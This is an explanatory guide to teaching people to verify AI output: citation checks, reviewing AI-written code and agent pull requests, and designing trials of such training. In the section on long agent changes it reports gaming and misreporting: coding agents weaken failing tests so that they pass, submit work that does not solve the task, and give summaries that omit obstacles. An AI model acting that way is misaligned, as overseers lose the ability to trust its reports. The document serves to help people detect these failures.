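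| Record the check | Write down the passage, the verdict and what remains unchecked | 1 minute a claim | Nothing by itself, but people may fill it in without looking |

No one seems to have timed these steps separately. The times are rough guesses, and a trainer should replace them with measurements from their own staff.

*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) recommends verifying every generated reference by default, which is sensible for checking that a reference exists and its details are correct. If a third of a model's references are invented, a one-minute search saves time on average whenever a fake one would waste more than about three minutes. But checking the existence and details of thirty references would take an hour, and an article in the Law Society Journal warns that verification can take more time than AI saves. Reading thirty papers to see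 whether they support the claims they are cited for would take days, so that check has to concentrate on the claims that matter.

A failed search doesn't prove that a reference is fake. A lesson plan on CORA, a site where librarians share assignments, points out that indexes often lack older books and regional journals. It tells students to try another database or the journal's own site before drawing a conclusion, and not to use the reference until they have found the source.

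### One citation from start to finish

Suppose a product manager has to decide whether a company's chatbot should display search results beside its answers. The manager asks another chatbot for a briefing, and that chatbot writes that displaying search results makes users trust a chatbot more. It cites a real paper, *Catch Me if You Search* by Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025).

The manager's decision depends on this sentence, so it goes on the list. A sentence about how many people use chatbots can wait, because an error in the number wouldn't change the decision.

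A title search finds the paper at once. Someone who stopped here would accept the claim.

The record shows that the briefing has the right first author but three invented co-authors. This fault is common in references to real papers. In Topaz and colleagues' audit, such references had the right journal and year more than 95% of the time, but the right authors only 52% of the time. The manager corrects the names and carries on, since a wrong author list doesn't show whether the claim is true.

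The manager then opens the paper. Its introduction contains a sentence that appears to support the briefing: search results "may positively influence users' overall evaluations of the system". But Nahar and colleagues went on to test this possibility, and the results went the other way. On average, people who saw no search results rated the model 3.55 out of 5, those who saw results rated it 3.34, and those who searched for themselves rated it 3.33. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) calls answers "misgrounded" when their sources don't support them, and suggests that these answers may be more harmful than invented court cases.

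The manager still doesn't know whether search results affect trust in general. These ratings come from one experiment with American adults and models from 2024. They also combine trust with other qualities, such as likability and helpfulness. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier work in which people thought better of AI systems that showed their reasoning or sources. The manager should therefore search for "search results and trust in chatbots", since a search for evidence that trust rises will tend to find studies in which it did.

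Sources that copy one another count as one source. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for a well-known paper in 16 other papers, possibly because a website's "cite" button supplied it.

The manager's record might read:

One example of a citation check concerns the claim that search results make users trust a chatbot more. The cited paper is real, though the citation's list of co-authors had to be corrected. However, the paper contradicts the claim, since users rated the model slightly lower with search results (about 3.3 out of 5, against 3.55). The check did not cover other studies.

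### Do search results help people notice errors?

The paper in the example also tested whether outside sources help people judge a model's answers. Nahar and colleagues showed each of 560 people nine questions with answers from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3.1. Three answers were correct, three contained a small error and three a large one. One group saw only the answers, and another also saw the top three Google results for each question. A third group had to run a search and upload a screenshot. Everyone rated each answer's accuracy, and their confidence in that rating, from 1 to 5.

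| | No search results | Three results shown | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rating, correct answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Accuracy rating, small errors | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Accuracy rating, large errors | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| Confidence, correct answers | 3.91 | 4.09 | 4.32 |
| Confidence, small errors | 3.53 | 3.57 | 3.73 |
| Confidence, large errors | 3.74 | 3.68 | 3.90 |

Search results lowered people's ratings of wrong answers but not of right ones, whereas general suspicion would have lowered both. The gap in ratings between correct answers and those with small errors was 0.32 points without search results, 0.62 with them, and 0.74 when people searched for themselves. Even with search results, people rated answers with small errors above the middle of the scale, although about nine in ten searches had turned up a correct answer.

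People who ran their own search were clearly more confident than the others about correct answers. On small errors, no two groups differed reliably in confidence. On large errors, people who searched were reliably more confident than those who had been shown results, but not than those who had no results. This is reassuring, because a check that made people surer of wrong answers would be worse than no check.

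The experiment required people to search, so it can't show whether they would choose to search at work. It does suggest that learners should run their own searches in training. Ready-made search results exposed errors just as well, but only people who ran their own searches gave correct answers higher ratings.

### Asking a chatbot to do the checking

Looking up thirty references is tedious, and a chatbot with web search can do some of the work. Ali and Elawady assembled 100 references from student dissertations and planted 20 errors among them, ten invented works and ten real works with altered details. They then had two chatbots look up the references. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all ten invented works, and Gemini Flash 3.5 flagged nine, missing one with a title close to that of a real paper. The altered details were harder to catch, and Claude found only some of them.

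The pilot is encouraging but small. A checker that catches only 70% of invented references would still have about a 3% chance of catching ten out of ten. Ali and Elawady also don't report how many of the 80 sound references the chatbots wrongly flagged, and false alarms can take up a lot of time. When Xu and colleagues' software flagged 2,530 references in published papers, 16 research assistants spent about a month checking them. They found that 51% were valid, 19% pointed to non-academic sources such as websites, and only 29% were wrong. According to *HALLMARK*, the organisers of ICLR 2026, another AI conference, also reported a significant rate of false alarms from their automatic checker.

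Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat a non-existent work as real. McLaren and Rowe gave several AI applications a citation to a non-existent court case. Some identified it as fictitious, but others wrote convincing details about it. Xu and colleagues had 13 models judge 50 valid and 50 invalid references, and on average the models were right 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and their search tools may not have been working, so current chatbots probably do better. Even so, a user who asks only whether a reference is real gets another answer that needs checking. It is safer to ask for a link to the index record of every reference and then open the links.

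Agreement between models is a weaker signal. In Naser's audit, 95.6% of the titles that at least three models suggested matched a real record, compared with 16.5% of those that only one suggested. Students could use agreement to decide which papers to look up first, but filtering by it would discard real, obscure papers. Agreement also doesn't show whether a paper supports a claim.

Rao and colleagues gave models a small program that tests whether links work, and the share of broken links in their answers fell below 1%. The program would still have passed the misleading citation in the manager's briefing. Software can do much of the work of checking that sources exist and that citation details are correct, but for important claims a person should still read the cited passage.

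### What instruction has achieved

Many researchers believe they already check AI-generated references. Xu and colleagues surveyed 94 researchers, 75 of whom used AI tools. Of those 75, 87% said they always verify a reference from an AI tool, even if it looks perfect. But 41.5% of all 94 had copied reference details from the internet without checking them, and Xu and colleagues suspect that respondents overstated their diligence.

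They may well have done, since self-reports are a poor guide to behaviour, but the two answers don't contradict each other. The question about copying covered any reference from the internet, and two-thirds of those who admitted copying said they did so rarely. Other answers are more relevant to training. Among the AI users, 17% had cited a paper that an AI tool suggested without reading it in full. Only 57% of those who answered another question said they always check whether a cited paper contains the claim it is cited for.

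The University of Michigan Library's *Fake It ‘Til You Make It* describes two chemistry courses in which students wrote essays with chatbots and had to check every reference. A library lecture had covered the risk of invented references and how to verify details in databases. Students often spent more than an hour on the checks, yet 49% of the final reports still contained invented references. Of the references that students confirmed as real, only 58% were relevant to the essay.

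Armin Alimardani found similar problems among law students in the study *Borderline disaster*. The students had explicit training in responsible AI use, according to the University of Wollongong's *Why the use of GenAI in higher education is a cautionary tale*, and received feedback on their attempts, according to the study's abstract. Some still cited invented sources, and others cited real papers for claims the papers did not contain. Alimardani attributes this to "verification drift", in which people start out intending to check but lose their caution as they read polished prose. This is plausible, but finished assignments can't show when or why the students stopped checking.

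*Training Students to Identify and Correct Fabricated References in ChatGPT-Generated Literature Reviews* (Pratama, 2025) found that Indonesian students' essays contained fewer invalid references after a three-hour online session on academic writing and reference checking. The average number per essay fell from 2.26 to 0.67. But only 27 of the 34 students who attended completed both essays, and they wrote the second one straight after the training. The session also introduced research assistants that search for real papers, such as Elicit and Consensus, so students may have improved because they switched tools rather than because they checked more carefully.

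The Michigan, Wollongong and Pratama studies all lacked an untrained control group. There appears to be no controlled test of instruction in checking citations in libraries, law schools or ordinary classes. *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human-GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs* (2026) has the closest design. It randomly assigned students to check AI output against course materials, to attempt each task before consulting the AI, or to use the AI as they liked. A trial on citations could use the same three groups and count the errors left in essays written several weeks later. It should include real papers cited for things they don't show, because students who had learned only to search for titles would miss them.

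The University of Michigan Library recommends adding checkpoints that make verification visible. Teachers could ask students to hand in a record of their checks with the essay, including the passage that supports each important claim, and then open three of the sources at random. Alimardani needed hours to find the unreliable material in some of the law students' assignments, so such a record would also save marking time.

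## Teaching people to check AI-written code

Someone who doubts a piece of code can run it, often within seconds, whereas checking a citation means finding the source and reading it. They can also save the check as a test, a short program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. A test might take ten minutes to write, and they can then rerun it on every later version with almost no effort.

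Running code shows what it does with the inputs someone tried, but the user still has to know what it should have done. A program with a security hole can also run normally until someone attacks it. In a 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues, which *scicode-lint* (2026) summarises, developers with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Coding tools have changed too much since then for the result to show how risky they are today. But a 2025 survey also suggests that people's confidence in their checks has little to do with which checks they make.

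### How scientists check code now

Scientists who write their own programs often compute something nobody knows yet, so they can't tell whether the code is right just by looking at the result. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 506 accounts from such scientists, most of them at American universities. Each account described one recent task done with an AI tool and how the scientist decided the output was acceptable.

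| What they did | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot or other image | 16.2% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague to review it | 2.0% |

About half of the accounts included only one kind of check, often a weak one, though people may have checked more than they mentioned. Of the 88 people who had asked for help with a bug, 31 mentioned only running the code, which shows that an error message has gone but not that the answer is right. Another respondent described plots as "literally visually validated", but a plot of wrongly filtered data can look as tidy as a plot of the right data.

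Experienced programmers reported the same kinds of checks as beginners, and no more of them. Respondents' confidence in their ability to judge the output was also unrelated to the checks they reported. Confidence was higher among people who trusted the tool (r = 0.33) and among those who felt able to do the task alone (r = 0.30). A trainer who asks staff whether they feel able to check AI code will therefore learn little about whether they check it.

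A few respondents used better methods. One ran the code on two small data files whose answers were easy to work out. Others ran it on a dataset with a published or previously calculated result. These checks need no training in software engineering, so a course for scientists could start with them. Reading the code seems to be one of the first checks people drop under pressure. One respondent wrote that the more complicated code gets, "the less I read it".

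### Six steps to teach

The procedure below turns these scattered habits into a routine. No one seems to have tested it as a whole.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses | How people skip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking, write down what the code should do, with an example and its answer | Vague requests | Needs the user hasn't thought of | They let the model write the description |
| Read the change against that description | Rules the code ignores, changes nobody asked for | Lines that look right and aren't | They read the model's summary instead |
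| Run it on cases with known answers | Wrong results on ordinary inputs | Inputs nobody tried | They run it once and see no error message |
| Write tests for the edges, such as zero, an empty list or a value exactly on a limit | Failures on rare inputs | Edges the user can't imagine | They ask the model for tests and count them |
| Look for what is missing | Unfinished parts, missing safeguards | Gaps that neither the description nor experience suggests | Nothing on the screen reminds them |
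| Explain the code aloud or in writing | Lines the user doesn't understand, hidden assumptions | Mistakes the user and the code share | They paste in the model's explanation |

None of these steps reliably finds security holes. Automated review tools catch some of them, but important software also needs review by a specialist.

The description comes first because a user who writes it after seeing the code will tend to describe what the code does instead of what it should do. The description also supplies knowledge that the model may lack. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on small Python functions, each containing one planted bug. Anthropic's Claude caught all five textbook bugs, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule, in every run. For five other bugs that required knowledge of the field to recognise, its detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the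 function. One function interpolated rates by the wrong method. In all five runs, Claude missed this, questioned whether the data were sorted, and declared the code correct.

A panel of four models from three families had the same range of results on the bugs that needed specialist knowledge, so asking a different model isn't a reliable fix. Ten functions are too few to show how often AI review fails, but the failures have a general cause. A reviewer can't notice that code breaks a rule without knowing the rule. Trainees can leave most textbook errors to the model and spend their own time checking code against the rules of their laboratory or company.

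### A refund function that passes its tests

Suppose a shop offers coupons that take a fixed amount off a whole order. An employee wants code that calculates the refund when a customer returns some of the items. Before asking an AI for it, the employee looks up last month's records and finds a typical case. A customer bought items for $30 and $20 with a $10 coupon, paid $40, and returned the $20 item. The shop refunded $16, because the coupon had taken 20% off the whole order.

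The employee keeps this example back as a test and asks for a function that handles coupons and never refunds more than the customer paid. The model writes:

```python
def refund(prices, returned, coupon):
    paid = sum(prices) - coupon
    return min(returned, paid)
```

Here `prices` lists the price of every item in the order, and `returned` is the total price of the items the customer is returning. The code refunds either that total or the amount paid, whichever is smaller. The model also writes three tests, which all pass.

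| Order | Returned | Author of the test | Right answer | Code's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 and $20, no coupon | $20 item | Model | $20 | $20 |
| $30 and $20, $10 coupon | Everything | Model | $40 | $40 |
| $30, $30 coupon | Everything | Model | $0 | $0 |
| $30 and $20, $10 coupon | $20 item | Employee | $16 | $20 |

The model's tests have 100% coverage, meaning that they run every line of the code. But none of them includes a customer returning part of an order bought with a coupon, the only case in which it matters how the shop divides the discount. When the same model writes both the code and the tests, both can easily rest on the same misunderstanding, and then the tests will pass even though the code is wrong.

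The employee's test shows a loss of $4, but a larger loss is possible. If the customer returns the $30 item the next day, the code pays another $30, bringing the total refund to $50 on an order that cost $40. The total exceeds the limit even though each refund is within it.

The employee asks for a correction, and the model changes the code to multiply the returned item's price by the fraction of the order's full price that the customer paid. The two refunds are now $16 and $24, which add up to $40. The employee still needs to test edge cases. With three $10 items and a $10 coupon, each refund rounds to $6.67, and the three add up to $20.01, one cent more than the customer paid. An order of free items makes the code divide by zero.

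The function also keeps no record of earlier refunds, so it would pay twice for the same item. The employee is unlikely to notice this omission by studying the code, but might think of it by listing what the shop's staff do when they process a return by hand.

Explaining the original code to a colleague who knows the coupon rule would also have exposed the main error, because the person explaining the last line would have to say that the customer gets back the item's full price.

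A small study of novices suggests that it is hard to get people to do this work themselves. *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (2026) compared general-purpose AI tools with a tutor that recommended what to test but wrote no tests. The 18 participants produced more tests, and generally higher coverage, with the general-purpose tools. With the tutor, they spent longer developing tests and were more likely to run them and inspect the results. Neither consistently raised participants' ratings of their own knowledge. Marking trainees on the number of tests or their coverage would favour the general-purpose tools, and would also give the model's three refund tests full marks. It would be better to run trainees' tests on several faulty versions of the code and count how many versions fail.

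### What reviewers want and what changes their decisions

In most software teams, a programmer proposes a change in a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it becomes part of the product. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. Nearly four in five had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests.

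| | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Main reason to approve: tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Main reason to approve: reviewer can reason through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block a change if part of it remained uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would stop reviewing if ownership was unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

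Respondents were more likely to run or inspect tests for AI-written code (65.0%, compared with 52.1%), but less likely to consider passing tests enough. The refund example shows why both can be sensible. When Rahman and colleagues asked what made AI-written changes harder to approve, the most common complaint was that the AI lacked knowledge of the project, such as its business rules and earlier decisions.

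As evidence for AI-written changes, 35.6% of reviewers wanted a summary of which parts AI had generated and which parts a person had edited, and 33.9% wanted someone to state that they could explain and maintain the code. Both shares were at least twice as high as for changes written by people.

These are statements about what reviewers would do, and the questions about human work always came first, which encourages respondents to contrast the two. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) has the same weakness. It surveyed reviewers about changes that had already passed a project's automatic checks, and they were less willing to accept the AI-written ones without further explanation. The gap was largest for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, where 146 respondents rated the AI's change lower and 21 rated it higher. The paper treats its gaps as upper bounds because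 of the question order.

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants each accepted or rejected a proposed code revision. The revision was right for some participants and wrong for others, and was labeled as written by a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but participants accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex.

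The experiment varied only a label, whereas real reviewers may also know the author and the project. Still, it suggests that the suspicion people report may not make them stricter when they decide. Complexity looks like a more useful target for training. Reviewers can learn to ask for a sprawling change to be split into several small ones.

No one yet knows whether better evidence would improve reviewers' decisions. No experiment seems to have given some reviewers independently checked tests and others only a generated summary, then counted the faults each group caught. Rahman and colleagues call for a study like this. Until someone runs it, a course should teach people to ask for evidence they can check themselves, such as a command that reruns a test, because that at least makes checking easier.

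Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub during 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the first half of each person's record to 36.8% in the second half, and comments on individual lines became about a fifth less frequent. The approval rate for changes written by people did not rise over the same months.

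Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust. But better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments, and they didn't measure its quality. A team could test which explanation applies to its reviewers by occasionally putting a known fault in the review queue, with safeguards to keep it out of the product.

### Courses in which students had to explain or repair code

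No randomised trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared people trained to review or debug AI-written code with untrained people, whether beginners or professionals. The closest evidence comes from university courses.

*Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor and colleagues, 2026) describes an introductory programming course with 96 students at Utah State University. Students could use AI freely on their assignments, but each week they had a 15-minute interview with a teaching assistant. The assistant asked how their code worked and why they had written it that way, and had them run a set of test cases. The interview counted for 70% of the assignment's grade, and a student who missed it got zero for the whole assignment.

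At the end of the course, 65% of the students agreed that the interviews had helped them avoid relying too much on AI, and 90% said the interviews had motivated them to understand their code. Their scores on two written exams did not differ significantly from those of the two previous years, when the course banned AI. On the first exam they scored about 2% higher than each earlier class, with p-values of 0.08 and 0.09.

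Pasted text also rose to 68.1% of the characters students entered in assignments, from 61.0% the year before. Yet students spent about as long on their assignments as earlier students had. Fowles and colleagues suggest that preparing for the interviews kept them working on the code.

The effect of the interviews is unknown because no class used AI without them. They may have kept AI use from lowering exam scores, or scores might have stayed stable without them. The lecturer also moved lectures to video that year and used class time for exercises, which could have raised scores by itself. The exams tested students on Python and on tracing what short programs do, but not on finding faults in AI-written code. Reading code is part of checking it, so the stable scores are reassuring, but they don't show that students got better at checking.

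The interviews take 24 hours of staff time a week for 96 students, or about two hours for each of the 11 assistants. An employer could use a shorter version for important changes. The Utah students were given their test cases, so it would be worth asking trainees to bring one of their own. It would also be worth asking them to predict what happens if the interviewer changes a line, because a memorised explanation would not be enough to answer that.

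In a C programming course at the University of Auckland, students repaired faulty code instead of explaining it. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,636 sessions by 917 students, who wrote prompts and received code from GPT-4o-mini. When the code was right, the software usually swapped it for a version with a small planted bug.

Students tended to fix planted bugs by editing the code, but more often clarified the prompt when it had caused the failure. Their next attempt succeeded more often after planted bugs, perhaps only because one wrong line is easier to fix than a misunderstood task. It is useful to teach people to tell the two kinds of failure apart, because someone who keeps rewording a clear request may never look at the faulty line.

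The software also ran hidden tests and reported any failure. Students therefore practised finding a fault they knew was there, whereas at work they would first have to suspect one. The study had no group without planted bugs, so it doesn't show whether students checked code better afterwards. An employer could adapt the exercise by leaving some of the code correct and withholding the test results until trainees have decided whether to accept the code.

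Trainees who find a failure also need a method for finding its cause. Pădurean and colleagues review earlier research which found that beginners often change something and rerun the program without any idea of the cause. Before trainees edit anything, a trainer can ask them to write down which line they suspect and what they expect to see if they are right.

### When an agent delivers a long change

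Coding agents are AI systems that plan a task, edit many files, run tests and submit the result with little help. The user may receive 2,000 changed lines, which would take nearly seven hours to read at five lines a minute. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset received no review. AI agents did most of the reviewing that did occur, and people often took part by giving the agent further instructions.

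Users of agents tend to check a plan, a test report or a summary instead of the code. The agent usually writes all three, so they are more like the refund tests the model wrote than the ones the employee wrote. Work that looks finished may not solve the task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an evaluation of four models in which one model submitted work in every trial but solved the task in only 44% of them, according to an outside check.

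**The plan.** A user can read the agent's plan in minutes, before the agent has built anything on a misunderstanding. The best method is to check that the plan includes each rule from the description written beforehand. If the refund plan doesn't mention how to divide a coupon, the user can add the rule. However, the agent may not follow a good plan, and people can approve a plan as automatically as they approve code. Some interfaces therefore make users think about a plan before they can accept it.

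Jarmak separates two ways a check such as a test report can fail. It may not have run properly on the current version of the code, or it may be unable to tell good work from bad. Rerunning the tests on a fresh copy deals with the first problem. For the second, the user can first look at any changes to the tests, because an agent can make a failing test pass by weakening it. Another quick method is to break an important line on purpose. If every test still passes, the tests don't check what that line does.

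An agent's summary of its work helps the user decide where to read, but it is a poor guide to what the agent left undone, since even recent models sometimes omit known obstacles. The user can ask for a list of skipped tests and unfinished parts, then compare the summary with the list of changed files that version control records automatically. A changed file that the summary doesn't mention is a good place to start reading.

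The six steps still apply to a long change, but the user has to do more of the work before the agent starts. The user should write a few tests from known cases and keep them where the agent can't edit them. Splitting the task into parts small enough to review also helps, given how people judged complex code in the experiment. When the agent finishes, the user can run those tests, then read in full only the parts where a mistake would do serious damage, such as those that move money, delete data or decide who has access.

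Practice should follow the same order. Trainees could receive a code change presented as finished, with an accurate test report and a summary that leaves out one unfinished part, and have 20 minutes to decide whether to accept it. As in other practice sessions, some of the changes should be complete and correct.

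## Testing whether the training worked

Trainees who find the unfinished part of a code change in a practice session may still miss one at work a month later. Many organisations never find out, because they judge a course by a feedback form or a quiz on the last day. Both are cheap, but neither measures what people do when the AI gives a wrong answer.

### What feedback forms and quizzes miss

A feedback form shows how much people enjoyed a course, which may not match how much they learned. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) argues that students reward AI tutors for features that make learning feel easy, such as smooth conversation and instant answers, and that these features may weaken learning. The argument rests on older psychology, not on tests of courses about checking AI, but feedback on those courses could mislead in the same way. Staff who miss four out of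 five planted errors in an exercise will probably enjoy the session less than a lively talk, but may learn more from it.

People are also poor judges of their own results. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 246 people used ChatGPT to help them solve 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. Their confidence averaged 77 out of 100 on wrong answers and 82 on right ones, so it was little help in spotting mistakes.

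ChatGPT may not have caused the overestimates. A second experiment offered a bonus for accurate estimates and included people who worked without AI. They overestimated their scores by 3.9 points, and ChatGPT users overestimated theirs by 3.8. An evaluator who asked either group how they had done would have got a figure far too high.

Fernandes and colleagues found that people who rated their technical understanding of AI higher overestimated their scores slightly more, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.20 in the two experiments. That accounts for about 4% of the variation between people, and the researchers advise caution about correlations this small. This is much weaker evidence than a press release on the study, HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, suggests by quoting one of them as saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". Because participants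 rated their own AI literacy, the link may only mean that people who are confident in their knowledge are also confident in their scores. It doesn't show that courses make people overconfident, but it is a good reason not to count a rise in self-rated AI literacy as success.

Self-ratings can also miss a real change. The French workshop doubled the rate at which pupils asked follow-up questions after a vague prompt, but it barely changed their answers to a questionnaire about AI. Across all the pupils that Clerc and colleagues tested, the quality of final answers had almost no correlation with scores on that questionnaire (r = 0.01) or on one about how pupils monitored their own thinking (r = 0.04). Similarly, the researchers who said they always verify AI-generated references may not always do so.

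Tests with right and wrong answers work better than self-reports. *GLAT* (2024), which presents a test of generative-AI literacy, reports that students' scores on the test predicted how well they did on tasks with a chatbot, while their self-reported skill with ChatGPT did not. But doing well with a chatbot is not the same as catching its mistakes, and a knowledge test can easily measure the wrong knowledge.

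*AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (Bogart, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) describes a robotics course for the US Navy that included six units on using AI, each with a quiz before and after. Quiz scores rose sharply (p = 0.0002 in the second of two cohorts), but scores on a general AI-literacy test did not rise significantly in either cohort (p = 0.165 and 0.28). The quizzes used the same questions both times, so some of the gain may have come from seeing them twice. The general test also had faults. One question in the first version assumed that people understand irony better than AI does, which was no longer reliably true.

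Each cohort had only 13 trainees, and the paper reports both 3 and 12 as the number from the first cohort who took the final test. These results therefore can't show that the course taught nothing general. The course also left out its unit on language models, so we can learn little from it about checking a chatbot's answers.

Bogart and colleagues had more success with questions that described a situation at work and asked what to do. Scores on these questions correlated at 0.70 with a task in which trainees explained their decisions and at 0.61 with one in which they trained an image-recognition system, compared with 0.24 and 0.43 for the general test. However, the general test better predicted results on a third task, and only ten people had results for every test and task, which gives the 0.70 correlation a 95% confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.92. The trainees also took the scenario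 questions only after the course, so their scores can't show what they had learned.

### Designing a test

Suppose the company with the refund assistant wants to know whether its practice session works. A sound test would go as follows.

1. Before training starts, write down the main result to be measured and the smallest improvement that would justify the cost. Otherwise it is tempting to pick whichever result looks best afterwards.
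2. List the staff who are due to take the course, and let a computer choose half of them to go first. The others take it after the test, so nobody misses out. Comparing volunteers with everyone else would not work, because volunteers are probably more careful to begin with.
3. Give both groups the same assistant and the same policy manual. In the trials of doctors in Pakistan everyone had taken the course, which is why nobody can say how much it helped.
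4. Wait several weeks, then give everyone new refund requests, without the checklist or the trainer.
5. Let staff decide whether to consult the assistant and what to ask it.
6. Plant errors in the assistant's answers to a random selection of the requests, including some omissions. Random selection keeps the hardest requests from all coming with wrong answers.
7. Have someone who doesn't know who took the course mark the finished replies. Count the wrong advice that staff accepted and the right advice that they rejected, and record how long they took.
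8. Include everyone from step 2 in the results, even those who skipped the session or clicked through it. Dropping them would favour the course, as it may have favoured the Estonian text.

Experimenters skip the fifth step most often. In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Steven Shaw, who ran the puzzle experiments with Gideon Nave, recommends giving people a working assistant that they are free to ignore, so that researchers can see whether they open it, what they type and whether they take its advice. The Estonian pupils saw only screenshots, so we can't tell from their results whether the text would have changed how often they turned to ChatGPT.

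If staff can choose whether to use the assistant, the acceptance rate for wrong answers can be misleading. Suppose half of the staff check everything and the other half accept whatever the assistant writes. If the course persuades the careful half to stop using the assistant, the rate among the remaining users rises from 50% to 100%, although nobody has become more careless. The main result should therefore be the number of wrong replies from the whole group on the requests with planted errors, including replies from people who didn't use the assistant. The rates among those who used it help explain that result.

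Marking the finished work also matters, because people's opinion of an answer can differ from what they do with it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and judged an AI system's ratings of the same videos, some of which contained planted errors. The experts flagged only 44% of the errors, but they changed only 21% of their own ratings on those items. Recording only what they flagged would probably have overstated how much the AI misled them.

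### How many people a test needs

A small test can easily miss a real improvement. The usual target is an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. For two equal groups, the number needed in each is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference to be detected, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. (It is not d', the measure of discrimination.) The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. To detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, n is 2 × 7.84 / 0.0625, or about 250 people in each group and 500 in all.

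In the Estonian trial, judging by the published figures, pupils' rates of accepting wrong answers had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, so a quarter of a standard deviation is about 7.5 points. The text appeared to reduce acceptance by 7.2 points. If that was its true effect, a trial with groups of 17 and 19 pupils had only about an 11% chance of detecting it.

Rearranging the formula gives the smallest difference that a trial of a given size has an 80% chance of detecting. The table lists this difference for trials from the earlier sections.

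| Trial | People compared | Smallest detectable difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru, text for Estonian pupils | 17 and 19 | 0.93 |
| Rismani and colleagues, video on a writing assistant | 48 in total | 0.81 |
| Clerc and colleagues, school workshop | 40 and 76 | 0.55 |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, overview for consultants | 119 and 125 | 0.36 |
| Fan and colleagues, training as if one were the model | 274 in total | 0.34 |
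| Chen and colleagues, one video against none | about 150 each | 0.32 |
| Shaw and Nave, bonus and feedback | 212 and 238 | 0.26 |

None of the trials could reliably detect an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation. The one that came closest tested a bonus and instant marking, not a course. Finding no effect in the smaller trials is therefore weak evidence that training fails. A large effect in a small trial is likely to be an overestimate, since only a large one would have been distinguishable from chance.

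Training whole classes or teams further raises the number of people needed, because people who share a teacher or manager tend to resemble one another. The sample must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the size of each class and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between classes. With classes of 20 and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so 250 people per group becomes about 730, or 37 classes. The Chinese trial of a fading checklist had six classes in each condition, although comparing classes with the same teacher recovers some of the lost precision.

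Evaluators can reduce the number of people they need by showing each person more wrong answers. Each Estonian pupil saw four, so one lucky guess moved a pupil's score by 25 points. If the errors are about equally hard to spot, showing 12 would cut the standard deviation of scores from about 30 points to 23, and about 150 people a group would then be enough to detect a change of 7.5 points. Testing people before the course as well would reduce the number needed by about a third, if scores before and after correlate at 0.6.

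A company with 40 staff can't run a conclusive test alone. With 20 people in each group, it would have a good chance of detecting a change only if it were at least around 27 points. It could pool its results with other firms that use the same course, or adopt a course already tested on a larger group.

### When nearly every answer is right

As with practice sessions, a test that used only real answers would contain few errors. If one answer in 100 is wrong and each person sees 20, most people will see no errors. A group of 250 would see about 50 in total, which is only enough to detect a change of at least about 27 percentage points in the share of errors they accept. Evaluators therefore have to plant errors, which creates two difficulties.

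The experts in *EduPanel* flagged 44% of planted errors and 10% of correct outputs. The table shows what those rates would mean for 1,000 outputs with different shares of errors.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors flagged | Correct outputs flagged | Share of flags that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 220 of 500 | 50 | 81% |
| 10% | 44 of 100 | 90 | 33% |
| 1% | about 4 of 10 | 99 | 4% |

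Reviewers who look useful in a test where half of the outputs are wrong would be a nuisance in an office where one in 100 is, because a larger share of their flags would be false alarms. Checking software has the same problem. According to *HALLMARK*, when 2% of references are invented, even the best independent checkers raise six to ten flags for each invented one they catch. An evaluator should adjust test results to the error rate in real work before deciding whether a course is worth buying.

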